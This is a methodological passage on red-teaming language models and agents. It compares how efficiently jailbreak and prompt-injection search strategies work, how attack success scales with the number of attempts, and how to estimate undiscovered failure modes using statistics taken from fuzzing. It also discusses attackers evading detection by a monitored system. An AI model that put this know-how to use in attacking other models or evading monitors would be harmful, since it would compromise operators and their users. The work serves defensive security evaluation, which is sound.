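Some attackers need more training for each new target. If that costs F per target and the tester has G goals for each, the number of targets needed is

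C / [G(s − a) − F].

Suppose F is 10 GPU-hours, or $20. Two targets are still enough to recover that cost if the trained method replaces GCG. If it replaces PAIR, it saves only $2.40 per target, so every additional target increases the loss.

These calculations assume that both methods succeed equally often and that the attacker works as well on later targets as on the first. Kwon and colleagues' attacker lost much of its lead on new targets, so it would take more targets to make up for the training. But PAIR's budget is small because its target was easy, and a harder target would make training look better. For a tester who wants a list of different weaknesses, the budget per failure mode is a better measure, because an attacker can use the same attack for 16,000 goals.

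### Why depth takes longer

A broad search of B independent attempts, run P at a time, takes about (B/P) · t, where t is the time per attempt. A deep search of K attempts has to wait for each result, so it takes K · (t + u), where u is the time needed to judge a reply and revise the attack.

Suppose each run of an agent takes 2 minutes, judging and revising together take 30 seconds, and the tester can run 100 attempts at once. A broad search makes 800 attempts in 16 minutes, plus the time to judge the last batch. A single deep search takes more than 33 hours to make the same number. Twenty deep searches of 40 attempts each, run side by side, finish in 100 minutes.

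PAIR's 30 conversations can likewise run in parallel, so its 90 attempts take about as long as three rounds of one conversation. TAP can also test its branches in parallel, but it must wait for the slowest one before choosing which to keep. A provider's rate limit reduces P, which reduces the advantage of breadth.

Running all attempts at once saves time, but it can also waste attempts when a tester needs only one success. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, a tester who makes one at a time and stops at the first success needs ten on average, while a tester who sends 100 together uses all 100.

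### Success against tokens

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, used AI agents to turn 30 published jailbreak attacks into programs with a common interface. They ran the programs on ten models with the same judge and plotted success rate against average tokens per query. PAIR and GTA, both feedback-driven attacks, had high success rates but used far more tokens than three other successful attacks, including ReNeLLM.

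Each attack ran with the settings from its original paper, so the plot has only one point per attack. It can't show whether PAIR would have done as well with half the tokens, or whether the attacks that used fewer tokens would have improved with more. A token from a small attacker model also counts the same as one from a large model.

The comparison of search strategies has similar limits. On GPT-4, attacks that used the target's replies succeeded 71.5% of the time on average, compared with 45.0% for attacks that sampled many variants. On GPT-5.1, sampling led by 50.9% to 26.8%. But the sampling group contained only five attacks, and two were versions of the same attack, with success rates of 94% and 90%. The other three averaged about 24%, slightly less than the attacks that used replies. The reversal on GPT-5.1 depends on one unusually effective attack and is weak evidence about sampling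 in general.

The study also counted the tokens used in preparation, which most comparisons omit. In a sample of 12 attacks, writing and checking each program took 3.86 million tokens on average, most of them cached. Spread over 100 goals, that is 38,600 tokens per goal, more than Crescendo used per attack in Song and colleagues' tests.

### A penalty for extra calls

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tried in October to build cost into the success rate itself. They argue that every additional call to the target gives its operator another chance to notice the attack. A failed attack scores 0, and a successful one scores

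1 − c · (K/N)²,

where K is the number of calls after the first, N is the method's own limit on them, and c is 0.2. The final score is the average over all goals.

A penalty for the number of steps used lowered GCG's score on Vicuna 7B from 54% to 45.3%, with a limit of 250 steps, and PAIR's from 17% to 13.6%, with a limit of 20. PAIR lost exactly a fifth of its score on all three models in the study because the calculation treated every successful run as having used all 20 steps, so the penalty did not reflect how quickly PAIR succeeded. GCG also ran to its limit, but the calculation counted only its steps up to the one with the lowest loss.

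Counting calls to a monitored system is reasonable, but this penalty isn't well justified. Menon and Cheng did not derive its size or shape from data on detection. Because the penalty depends on each method's own limit, a success after 20 calls out of 20 scores the same 0.8 as a success after 250 out of 250. If each call had an independent 1% chance of detection, the attacker would escape notice 82% of the time over 20 calls but only 8% over 250.

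The argument about detection also applies poorly to GCG, which requires the target's weights, so an attacker can run the whole search on a private copy and send only the finished input to the monitored system. Menon and Cheng recommend reporting the ordinary success rate alongside theirs. Reporting the number of calls would be more useful than applying the penalty, since readers could then use their own estimate of the risk of detection.

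### When success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They compare violating the first condition to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

Unequal numbers of attempts violate the first condition and can make the weaker method look stronger. Suppose attempts are independent, and each has a 4% chance of success with method A and 2% with method B, whatever the goal. With 10 attempts per goal, A would be expected to succeed at least once on 34% of goals. With 100 attempts per goal, B would be expected to reach 87%, and A would reach 98%.

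The published comparison, which allowed GCG one reply per goal and the other method 392, had this flaw. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting GCG as successful if any of 392 inputs from its 500 steps works. That would equalize the attempts, but GCG would still have used far more computation to produce its inputs. The result would show which method does better with equal access to the target, but a tester with a fixed compute budget would need a different comparison.

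They also recommend comparing every new attack with plain repetition. They sent each of 160 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with the model's randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 published attacks had scored 88% with about 50 attempts, though under a different judge, and many of the others had scored below 60%. The 83% figure probably overstates how well repetition works, because the researchers found that many of the 160 requests were not really harmful.

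Equal budgets don't satisfy the second condition if the judge makes different errors on different methods. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two targets both fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each target's replies correctly. It still reports failure rates of 60% and 46%, because it raises more false alarms on one target and misses more failures on the other. The same can happen with two attacks on one target. GCG's unreadable suffixes may make the target produce nonsensical replies that a judge mistakes for successes, so testers need to check the judge's accuracy separately for each method.

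## How returns diminish and when each strategy pays

A search that keeps sampling from the same source finds the easy failures first and then keeps finding them again. If one attempt exposes failure mode i with probability pᵢ, then n independent attempts all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)^n. The expected number of modes found is therefore

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n], summed over all modes.

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) uses this formula for the bugs a fuzzer finds. It has the same form as the earlier formula for distinct failures, but n counts all attempts instead of only the successful ones.

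Suppose a target has fifty failure modes, ten easy and forty rare. An unguided attempt triggers each easy mode with probability 0.001 and each rare mode with probability 0.00001. The last column of the table shows how many more attempts it would take to find the next new mode at the current rate.

| Attempts so far | Easy modes found | Rare modes found | Total | Attempts per new mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
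| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.7 | 246 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 3.8 | 13.8 | 2,760 |
| 100,000 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 35.3 | 6,800 |

After 10,000 attempts, the search has found each easy mode about ten times, and finding a new mode takes 29 times as many attempts as it did at the start.

### When an optimization run pays for itself

Sampling takes 1/p attempts on average to find a single mode with probability p. An optimization run that costs as much as c attempts and succeeds with probability s takes c/s attempts per success. Optimization is therefore cheaper when

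p < s/c.

With c = 100 and s = 0.8, the threshold is 0.008, so optimization is the better use of the budget for any mode that fewer than one in 125 unguided attempts trigger. The threshold depends heavily on how the budget is measured. By Beyer and colleagues' compute figures, a 250-step run of GCG uses as much computation as 23,000 replies, which lowers the threshold to about 0.000035.

When an output's probability p is far below 1/n, a sample of n will almost always contain no instances of it, whether p is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰ (Wu and Hilton, 2024, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*). Wu and Hilton tested small language models on outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model. Plain sampling would usually have missed the output entirely. Methods that searched for inputs likely to produce it,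 including one adapted from GCG, gave better estimates. Wu and Hilton warn that these methods will probably fail too if examples are hard to find.

The break-even rule considers one mode at a time, so it favors optimization too much when the aim is to find many modes. Suppose the tester can direct an optimization run at a chosen mode, and it succeeds 30% of the time. The threshold is then 0.003, and each of the fifty modes in the example has a probability below it. But an unguided attempt can find any of the modes. Before any modes are found, their probabilities add up to 0.0104, so sampling finds new modes more than three times as fast as directed runs. A tester who wants a list of modes should therefore compare the total probability of the modes not yet found with s/c times the chance that a successful run finds a new one.

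### Three ways to spend 10,000 attempts

The table compares sampling with two kinds of optimization when each method gets 10,000 attempts. Both kinds of optimization make 100 runs of 100 attempts each. In free optimization, a run may end in any mode the optimizer can reach. Each run has an 80% chance of success, but 60% of the successes fall into one mode and 10% into each of four others. Directed optimization makes two runs on each of fifty known categories, one for each mode, and each run has only a 30% chance of success.

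On the hardened target, every unguided probability is 1,000 times lower. Free runs succeed 40% of the time and directed runs 5%.

| Search | Modes found, original target | Modes found, hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 13.8 | 0.1 |
| Free optimization | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Directed optimization | 25.5 | 4.9 |

Most of the 13.8 modes that sampling finds are the ten easy ones. On a target with only the forty rare modes, it would find 3.8, fewer than free optimization would.

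Free optimization finds so few modes because it can reach only five. It has found 4.7 of them after 30 runs, and the remaining 70 runs add about a third of a mode. Raising its success rate to 100% would add almost no modes. If its successes were spread evenly across all fifty modes, it would find 40 at the same 80% success rate. The spread of an attacker's successes can therefore affect how many modes it finds far more than its success rate does.

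The figure for directed optimization, 50 × (1 − 0.7²) = 25.5, assumes that every category on the list corresponds to a real weakness. Runs aimed at categories that don't will produce nothing, and at least 28 of the fifty have to be real for directed optimization to beat sampling. The figure also assumes that the tester makes the second run even when the first has succeeded. Moving those runs to categories where no run has succeeded yet raises the total to 30.

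Sampling does very badly on the hardened target because of the assumption that hardening lowers the success rate of unguided attempts far more than that of optimized ones. If hardening had divided the unguided success probabilities by less than about 16, sampling would still have come first. Franco's comparison of three Anthropic models somewhat supports the idea that feedback matters more on resistant targets, but it can't show whether the assumed factor of 1,000 is realistic.

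The two kinds of optimization tie on the hardened target only at this budget. With 20,000 attempts, directed optimization would find 9.3 modes, while free optimization would still find five. At the budget where they tie, directed optimization's results vary more. It commonly finds anywhere from three to seven modes, whereas free optimization finds exactly five in 93% of trials.

### Starting broad and then switching

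A tester can also start with one strategy and switch when its returns fall. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) analyzes this choice for ordinary software. It divides a program's possible inputs into classes, where either every input in a class reveals the same error or none reveals an error. Random testing takes one unit of time per test and may test the same class repeatedly. Systematic testing takes c units per test but reaches a new class every time. Random testing slows exponentially as discoveries accumulate, while systematic testing keeps a steady pace.

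In one of their examples, a program has 1,000 classes of equal size, of which 15 contain errors, and a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one. After 800 units of time, random testing has found 8.2 errors on average and systematic testing has found 6. After 1,600 units, both have found about 12, and systematic testing is ahead from then on.

Böhme and Paul also derive a limit on how expensive a systematic test may be. If the aim is to test classes that contain a share x of all inputs, random testing is faster once c exceeds roughly

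1/(ex − ex²),

where e is about 2.718. For 90% of inputs, the limit is 4.1. In their simulations, systematic tests often had to be much cheaper than the limit suggests. However, they could be more expensive when a few classes were huge and a very large number were tiny. A language model's failures may look more like this second case. The analysis also favors systematic testing in one respect, because it assumes that every systematic test reaches its class, while a directed attack often fails.

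Böhme and Paul propose starting with random tests and switching when systematic ones are expected to discover more classes per unit of time. Across 24,000 simulations, this did about as well as the better of the two methods or beat both. The rule also helps in the fifty-mode example. For roughly the first 1,300 attempts, sampling finds new modes faster than directed runs do, and it finds 7.8 in that time. The rest of the budget is enough for 87 directed runs on the remaining categories, which find another 26.1. The total is 33.9, compared with 30 for directed runs alone, provided the tester can tell which categories sampling has already covered.

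On the hardened target, sampling is never worth using. It is better to start with free optimization than with directed attacks because its runs succeed 40% of the time, compared with 5% for directed runs, although many of its successes repeat a mode already found. The first 28 free runs find 3.7 modes, after which a directed run is more likely than another free run to find a new one. Using the other 72 runs for directed attacks brings the total to 7.3 modes, compared with 4.9 when either method is used for all 100.

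Persisting with one difficult category can lose much of this advantage. Böhme and Paul cite earlier work by Arcuri and colleagues, who found that random testing scales better with the number of targets than a method that stays on each target until it succeeds.

### The rising price of new discoveries

How fast returns diminish depends on how much the modes differ in probability. Suppose a target has one mode with probability 1/10, one with 1/100, one with 1/1,000 and so on. Finding a mode with probability p usually takes about 1/p attempts, so 10,000 attempts find 3.7 modes on average, 100,000 find 4.7 and a million find 5.7. Each additional mode takes ten times as many attempts as the one before.

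Böhme and Falk observed diminishing returns in fuzzing. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, and recorded the crashes, known vulnerabilities and newly covered parts of each program. In most of their data, each doubling of computing power added about the same number of discoveries, though in some programs it added fewer. They concluded that finding new bugs at a steady rate requires exponentially more machines.

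They also report that 512 machines would take less than a minute to find the vulnerabilities that one machine finds in 5 hours and 40 minutes. This follows from their method of simulating extra machines by dividing the recorded times. Their estimate of the computing power needed to find new bugs is optimistic because they assume that machines share discoveries instantly.

The pattern fails if all bugs are equally likely or if only one remains, as Böhme and Falk acknowledge. In one program, the fuzzer's progress suddenly sped up, and three months of fuzzing showed two phases of steady growth per doubling. The fifty-mode example also departs from the pattern. Its rare modes are all equally likely, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 attempts finds 21.5 new ones.

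*UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that well-coordinated fuzzers sped up by a larger factor than the increase in machines, even after accounting for the time they spent communicating. This is evidence against the claim that finding the same bugs twice as fast requires twice the machines. It is weaker evidence about new bugs, which could still become exponentially harder to find.

In a preliminary test by Böhme and Falk, coverage grew not much faster with 32 feedback-guided fuzzers that did not share their discoveries than with 32 unguided ones. Sharing a common collection of useful inputs helped greatly. A common archive may likewise help parallel red-teaming searches, though the test involved only ordinary software.

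The exponential growth in effort also applies only to a fixed way of generating inputs. Cornelius Aschermann, one of the practitioners Böhme and Falk consulted, pointed out that better mutations and feedback can reduce the effort needed to find individual bugs by orders of magnitude. In the formula, a better attacker raises the pᵢ, whereas more machines raise n.

### Why success rates can follow a power law

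In Hughes and colleagues' best-of-N experiment, success grew roughly as a power law in the number of attempts, although for a single goal with success probability p on each attempt, the chance that it remains unbroken falls exponentially. At p = 0.01, every 69 attempts cut that chance in half. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found this exponential decline for each of the 159 requests in the original data, and the power law only in the average over requests.

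This pattern of diminishing returns comes from mixing easy and hard goals. After n attempts on each goal, most goals whose chance of success per attempt, p, is well above 1/n have been broken, and most of those with p well below 1/n have not. The share still unbroken therefore depends on the share of goals with p below about 1/n. If the share of such goals is proportional to (1/n)^b, the unbroken share also declines in proportion to (1/n)^b.

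Schaeffer and colleagues state this precisely. Suppose that, near p = 0, the density of goals with success probability p is C · p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. Averaging the failure probabilities over all goals then gives, for large n,

−log(ASR@n) ≈ C · Γ(b) · n^(−b).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which gives a fixed number for each b. When ASR is close to 1, the left side is approximately the share of unbroken goals. With b = 0.5, each halving of that share takes four times as many attempts. The chance that any one goal stays unbroken falls exponentially with more attempts, at a rate specific to that goal, but the goals that remain are increasingly the hard ones.

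They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a true power law implies that the hard goals have this distribution. Llama 3 8B is an exception that fits this explanation. Its success rate rose faster than any power law, and every request succeeded within the budget, so there was no group of very hard goals to slow the average.

Schaeffer and colleagues also use the distribution to forecast b, by fitting it to the success rates of individual goals. On simulated data, this was as accurate as fitting the average curve directly but needed 100 to 10,000 times less sampling.

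### A drifting exponent and two separate budgets

In September 2026, Biroli challenged the fixed power law. Both sides agree that averaging over goals produces the curve, but they disagree about how many very hard goals there are. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of a goal's success probability follows roughly a bell curve across goals. This makes extremely hard goals rarer than a power law requires, and the exponent rises slowly with more attempts. In the measurements, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of leveling off. A forecast that keeps the early exponent will therefore underestimate how many goals attackers will eventually achieve.

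The model also treats the number of changed versions of the input, N, separately from the number of replies to each version, M. If version a succeeds with probability pₐ on each reply, the chance that a goal survives the whole attack is

[average over versions of (1 − pₐ)^M]^N.

Suppose half of the possible changes have a 20% chance of success on each reply and the other half never work. Testing ten different changes with one reply each succeeds at least once 65% of the time. Testing a single change with ten replies succeeds only 45% of the time, because there is a 50% chance that the change never works. Testing five changes with two replies each succeeds 63% of the time, so a small amount of repetition lowers the success rate only slightly.

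Biroli's model uses five fitted numbers per target to describe results for every combination of N and M. To test its forecasts, Biroli fitted it to attacks with up to 100 input changes on two Qwen models, then compared its predictions with a separate run of 10,000 changes. Under three sets of judge labels, the predicted share of unbroken goals was off by a factor of 1.05 to 1.23. A simple power law fitted to the same data was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20. Biroli's model also predicted results for requests left out of the fit.

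Other researchers had reported that success eventually grows faster than a power law. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of requests in a test set. Once attacks have succeeded on almost every other request, the curve follows the single hardest one, whose chance of resisting every attempt falls exponentially. When Biroli took random subsets of the requests, the shift away from a power law came later in larger subsets. This agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' account of Llama 3 8B.

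The forecasts are based on two open models and 400 requests from one dataset. The forecasting model also requires all input changes to come from the same random process, so it doesn't describe GCG, PAIR or any other attack in which one attempt builds on another.

All of these curves show the number of goals broken, not the number of distinct failure modes. The two are easy to confuse because the mathematics is the same as in the discovery formula, with goals in place of modes. A curve that has flattened near 100% doesn't show how many other weaknesses the target has.

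### Estimating what a search has missed

A real tester doesn't know the pᵢ, so they can't calculate when to switch strategies, but the number of failure modes seen only once is a useful clue. If most modes have appeared many times, the sampler has probably found nearly everything it can reach. If many have appeared only once, it has probably just missed others.

The Good–Turing estimate turns this into a number:

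chance that the next find is new ≈ f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of modes found exactly once and n is the number of finds. Suppose a tester has sorted 200 successful attacks into modes, and 12 modes contain a single attack. The estimated chance that the next success exposes a new mode is 12/200, or 6%. If 2% of attempts succeed, a new mode will take about 833 attempts. A directed run that costs 100 attempts and succeeds 30% of the time needs only 333 per mode, so it's time to switch.

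The estimate works because modes seen once and modes not yet seen have similar probabilities. When n counts all attempts, the expected value of f₁/n is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), and the expected chance that the next attempt exposes a new mode is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n. The terms for each mode differ only by a factor of 1 − pᵢ, which is nearly 1 for a rare mode. In the fifty-mode example, an average of 3.6 modes have appeared exactly once after 10,000 attempts, so the estimate is 0.00036 per attempt. This matches the true rate of one new mode per 2,760 attempts.

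The estimated chance of finding a new bug is slightly too high on average, but in a small sample it can easily be too low. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true chance was 27.7%. The estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of the samples, so it is not a reliable upper bound for any particular test.

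They also emphasize that the result depends on who does the sampling. With reports from users, it estimates the chance that the next user will meet an unknown bug, but with samples from an automated attacker, it estimates what that attacker will find next, which may have little to do with ordinary use.

### Software testing as species discovery

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these statistics to software testing from ecology, where researchers use them to estimate how many species a survey has missed. A test input corresponds to a captured animal, and its species can be any class the tester can recognize, such as the bug it triggers or the path the program takes through its code.

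In his main example, the fuzzer AFL tested an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about 1 in 142,000. At the fuzzer's speed, that meant one new path roughly every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and finding a new one would take about 15 minutes. AFL displayed the time since the last discovery, but this was a poor substitute for the estimate because it could change by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds.

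Böhme also estimated how many paths remained in total. The Chao1 estimator adds about

f₁²/(2f₂)

to the number already found, where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. With 447 paths seen once and 70 seen twice, it predicted about 1,430 more paths after 12 hours. The fuzzer found only 448 more in the rest of the week, and by then the estimator predicted just 16 beyond those. The early estimate was evidently much too high, so it would have been a poor basis for deciding how long to continue.

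The library never crashed during the week, so counting only crashes would have produced no singletons. Counting paths avoids this problem. A new kind of crash would also count as something new, so the chance of finding one can't exceed the chance of finding anything new. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme call the chance of finding a new kind of crash the residual risk and the chance of finding anything new the discovery probability. A red team that has seen no failures could set a similar bound by sorting all the target's replies, including harmless ones, into kinds. But the bound may be very loose, because a language model can keep producing new kinds of harmless replies indefinitely.

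In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) used Chao's estimator to estimate how many helpful prompt fragments their search had not yet found. Partway through a run, their forecasts of further improvement were off by about 5%. They caution that the estimate covers only what their sampling process could find. Likewise, if a red team estimates that no attacks remain to be found, that may mean only that its current attacker cannot find any more.

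### Why adaptive search breaks the estimates

Good–Turing estimation assumes independent draws from fixed probabilities. An adaptive search violates this assumption because it uses each result to change what it tries next. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the resulting error adaptive bias. In a feedback-guided fuzzer, the probability of finding a particular bug rises over time, because the fuzzer builds on inputs that have reached new parts of the program.

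Böhme's earlier experiment shows how large the error can be. Ten minutes into a run, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements and was forecast to reach 71.7% five minutes later. It reached 83.3%, because its adaptive search had suddenly opened up much more of the program. Still, eight of his eleven forecasts in this test were within one percentage point, and the later ones were generally better. The estimates therefore have some value despite the bias, but they can fail when a search makes a breakthrough.

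*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes adaptive bias as a continuing obstacle to estimating how much of a program a fuzzer can reach.

Red-teaming attackers can distort the estimate in either direction. In the fifty-mode example, free optimization produces about 80 successes in five modes, and each mode will usually have appeared several times. If no mode has appeared exactly once, the estimated chance of finding a new mode is zero. That is correct for this optimizer, but a tester who applies it to the target as a whole will overlook the other 45 modes.

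Directed optimization that skips broken categories has the opposite problem. It finds each mode only once, so every find is a singleton and the estimated chance that the next success is new stays at 100%, even after the search has broken all fifty categories and nothing remains to find. Novelty rewards and archives that reject near-copies have a milder version of the same effect, because they remove the repeats that the estimate relies on.

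A tester can restore independence by treating each complete search as one draw. Böhme's framework includes a version for draws that contain several species, which suits searches that find several modes. Suppose 20 searches start separately, share nothing and follow the same procedure. If six modes each turn up in exactly one search, another search should add about 6/20, or 0.3, new modes. Each search can adapt freely to its own results, but the searches can't share an archive, so the tester gives up the benefits of pooling discoveries to get a reliable estimate.

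## Experiments that compare strategies side by side

In the example with fifty failure modes, free optimization had the highest success rate but found the fewest modes. Researchers at Google saw a similar pattern on real agents in October 2026. *ASPIRE* describes their red-teaming program, which uses two language-model "experts" to propose prompt injections. The explore expert looks for harmful consequences that no test has produced yet. The exploit expert repairs tests that nearly worked and checks whether known vulnerabilities carry over to other settings. The researchers ran the program with each expert alone and then with both.

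### Exploring and exploiting

Each test combines a harmful consequence, an injection method and an environment, which is the place where the agent reads the planted text. A test succeeds only if the consequence occurs and the record of the run links it to the planted text. Each combination that succeeds at least once counts as one unique vulnerability. If the shop's support assistant gives away its discount code after reading a planted order note, and the same method works through a product review, the program has found two vulnerabilities. Ten different wordings of the attack in the order note would still count as one vulnerability.

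The target was an agent running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the same model wrote the attacks. The success rate is the share of tests that worked, not the share of goals.

| Search | Successful tests | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Explore expert only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Exploit expert only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Both experts | 52.4% | 96 |

If the two single-expert searches ran the same number of tests, the exploit expert had 14% more successes but found 70% fewer vulnerabilities. It found fewer vulnerabilities partly because the experiment restricted it to candidates from an initial survey of the agent's tools, so it could not add consequences that the survey had missed. A deep search without that restriction might have found more.

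The budget of the combined search is also unclear. A run has eight rounds, and each expert proposes up to eight tests per round, so one expert can run at most 64 tests and two can run 128. Unless the researchers raised the limit for the single experts, the combined search could have found its 15 extra vulnerabilities just by running more tests. Extra tests don't explain its higher success rate as easily, because running more tests doesn't by itself raise the share that succeed. The 52.4% success rate also comes from the AgentDojo benchmark alone, while the 96 vulnerabilities appear to include some from a second benchmark, AgentDyn.

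The 96 vulnerabilities involved 43 consequences and 40 environments but only six methods. The count therefore mostly reflects how many harmful things the agent could do and where the attack could reach it. A developer who fixes weaknesses by method would have a much shorter list.

The researchers also compared attacker models, and the one that succeeded more often found less varied vulnerabilities. On AgentDyn, the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite succeeded in 42.3% of tests and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 37.8%. But the vulnerabilities the smaller model found were concentrated on fewer consequences. Their normalized entropy, where 1 means an even spread, was 0.59, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

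Three other attackers succeeded in at most 0.7% of their tests on the same agents. These results are weak evidence about search strategy, because those attackers had to work with fixed user requests, while the Google program wrote both the user's request and the injection.

### A catalogue or one good starting attack

Damianakis and Psounis compared breadth and depth more cleanly in November 2026. Their program, AutoPI, attacked an agent running on Qwen3.6-35B in AgentDojo's scenarios, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. Qwen3.6-35B also wrote the injections, and the benchmark's program checked whether they worked.

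The program ran in three settings. The sweep tries AgentDojo's stock attack and then one injection for each of the catalogue's 132 categories. The sweep with rewrites also revises the attempts that fail. The refining setting only rewrites the stock attack. In every setting, the program stops attacking a scenario after its first success. A separate procedure then labels the successful injections using the catalogue's 34 broader technique classes.

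| Setting | Attempts per scenario, at most | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 133 | 24.4% | 26 |
| Sweep with rewrites | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| Refining the stock attack | 529 | 67.0% | 20 |

With equal limits on attempts, refining one attack broke more than 1.5 times as many scenarios as the sweep with rewrites, but found about a third fewer techniques. Refining found no new techniques after attempt 100, when it had found 20 and the sweep with rewrites had found 24. The sweep with rewrites then found seven more. Even the plain sweep found more techniques than refining did, with a quarter of the attempts and less than half the computation.

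As in the Google experiment, the deep search was narrow partly by design. The attacker's instructions in AutoPI are to keep the style of the attack it is rewriting, and 99% of the refined successes still used at least one technique from the stock attack. The result applies to refinement that stays close to the original attack, and an attacker allowed to abandon its starting idea might cover more.

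Refining also depends on a good starting point. The stock attack was written for AgentDojo and broke 10.4% of the scenarios there on its own. On IPI Arena, a benchmark with 41 scenarios in tool use, coding and computer use, the same text broke none. With 529 attempts per scenario, refining it broke 12 scenarios and the sweep with rewrites broke 14. That difference could easily be chance, but refining no longer had a large advantage.

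A tester can also run both searches. On AgentDojo, the two together broke 70.6% of the scenarios and covered 32 techniques. That was 2.4 percentage points and 12 techniques more than refining alone achieved at its full limit of 601 attempts, and it used a little over twice the computation.

### Success at equal cost

Damianakis and Psounis also compared AutoPI with three recent attackers. PIMiner builds a library of strategies by attacking a training target in advance. Climbing the Hill (CtH) trains its attacker by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust targets. AutoDojo needs no training and has a language model optimize injections against each new target.

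The budget for the main comparison of success rates was about 51 GPU-hours, the amount that the sweep with rewrites used on all of AgentDojo. This allowed up to 529 attempts per scenario with AutoPI, but only 41 with CtH and 32 with PIMiner. AutoDojo doesn't support the hardest of the benchmark's four groups of scenarios, so the last column excludes that group.

| Attacker | Share of the equal-cost budget used | All scenarios broken | Without the hardest group |
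|---|---|---|---|
| CtH | 100% | 84.1% | 96.9% |
| AutoPI, refining | 75% | 68.2% | 86.9% |
| PIMiner | 100% | 57.3% | 81.7% |
| AutoPI, sweep with rewrites | 100% | 42.9% | 73.6% |
| AutoPI, sweep | 30% | 24.4% | 50.8% |
| AutoDojo | About 300% | Not run | 62.2% |

The trained attacker, CtH, won clearly. It broke 42.6% of the scenarios on its first attempt, before feedback from the target could have helped. PIMiner also started well, at 31.9%, but it had built its library on AgentDojo against the same target, whereas CtH had trained on a related benchmark and other targets.

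Whether CtH's budget was equal depends on how much of its training is counted. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that training took at least 78 GPU-hours, which is more than the whole budget. They divided those hours across all of CtH's attempts on both benchmarks, so only part of them counted toward this test. A tester who had to train the attacker for this test alone would have used up the budget before making a single attempt. If a tester downloads the trained attacker and training isn't counted, the same budget covers 100 attempts per scenario, and CtH broke 87.4% of the scenarios with that many.

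AutoPI's attempts used the least computation, at about 0.6 GPU-seconds each, compared with 2.9 for AutoDojo, at least 4.7 for CtH with training included, and 14.5 for PIMiner. Per scenario broken, however, the sweep with rewrites used the most, at about 450 GPU-seconds, compared with about 230 for CtH and 210 for refining. The sweep is still an efficient way to find techniques.

On IPI Arena, the attackers performed almost equally well at equal cost. PIMiner broke 16 of the 41 scenarios, CtH 15 and the sweep with rewrites 14. PIMiner's library came partly from 20 of those scenarios; on the other 21, the sweep with rewrites broke 10, PIMiner 9 and CtH 8.

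### Coverage with unequal budgets

The coverage results come from a separate test, in which each attacker ran for as long as time and computing power allowed. AutoPI's sweep with rewrites could make five times as many attempts as its three rivals, which made about 100 per scenario. But the rivals used more computation than an equal split would have given them.

The sweep with rewrites covered 31 of the 34 techniques, PIMiner covered 22, and CtH and AutoDojo covered 21 each. Together, those three covered 28. CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as the sweep with rewrites, but one technique appeared in more than 99% of CtH's successes.

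AutoPI searches with the same catalogue that defines the score, so Damianakis and Psounis added two checks. One compares equal numbers of successes, and the other measures the distance between embeddings of the injections, with the details of the goal replaced by placeholders. The table gives averages for samples of 98 successes.

| Attacker | Techniques, all successes | Techniques, 98 successes | Mean embedding distance |
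|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, sweep with rewrites | 31 | 22.9 | 0.47 |
| AutoPI, sweep | 26 | 21.3 | 0.43 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 20.4 | 0.45 |
| CtH | 21 | 16.5 | 0.32 |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 18.9 | 0.26 |
| AutoPI, refining | 20 | 14.9 | 0.41 |

At equal sample sizes, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5. With a second embedding model, PIMiner's injections were the most varied, with a mean embedding distance of 0.53, compared with at most 0.50 for AutoPI.

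AutoPI's scores are lowered by the 98 scenarios that the stock attack had already broken, because those successes all have the same text apart from the goal. When Damianakis and Psounis left these scenarios out, the sweep with rewrites had the most varied injections according to both embedding models, and its lead in techniques grew, with 26.0 against PIMiner's 20.8. Leaving them out is a reasonable way to judge the sweep itself, which never ran on those scenarios, but a tester who runs the whole program still gets the repetitive successes.

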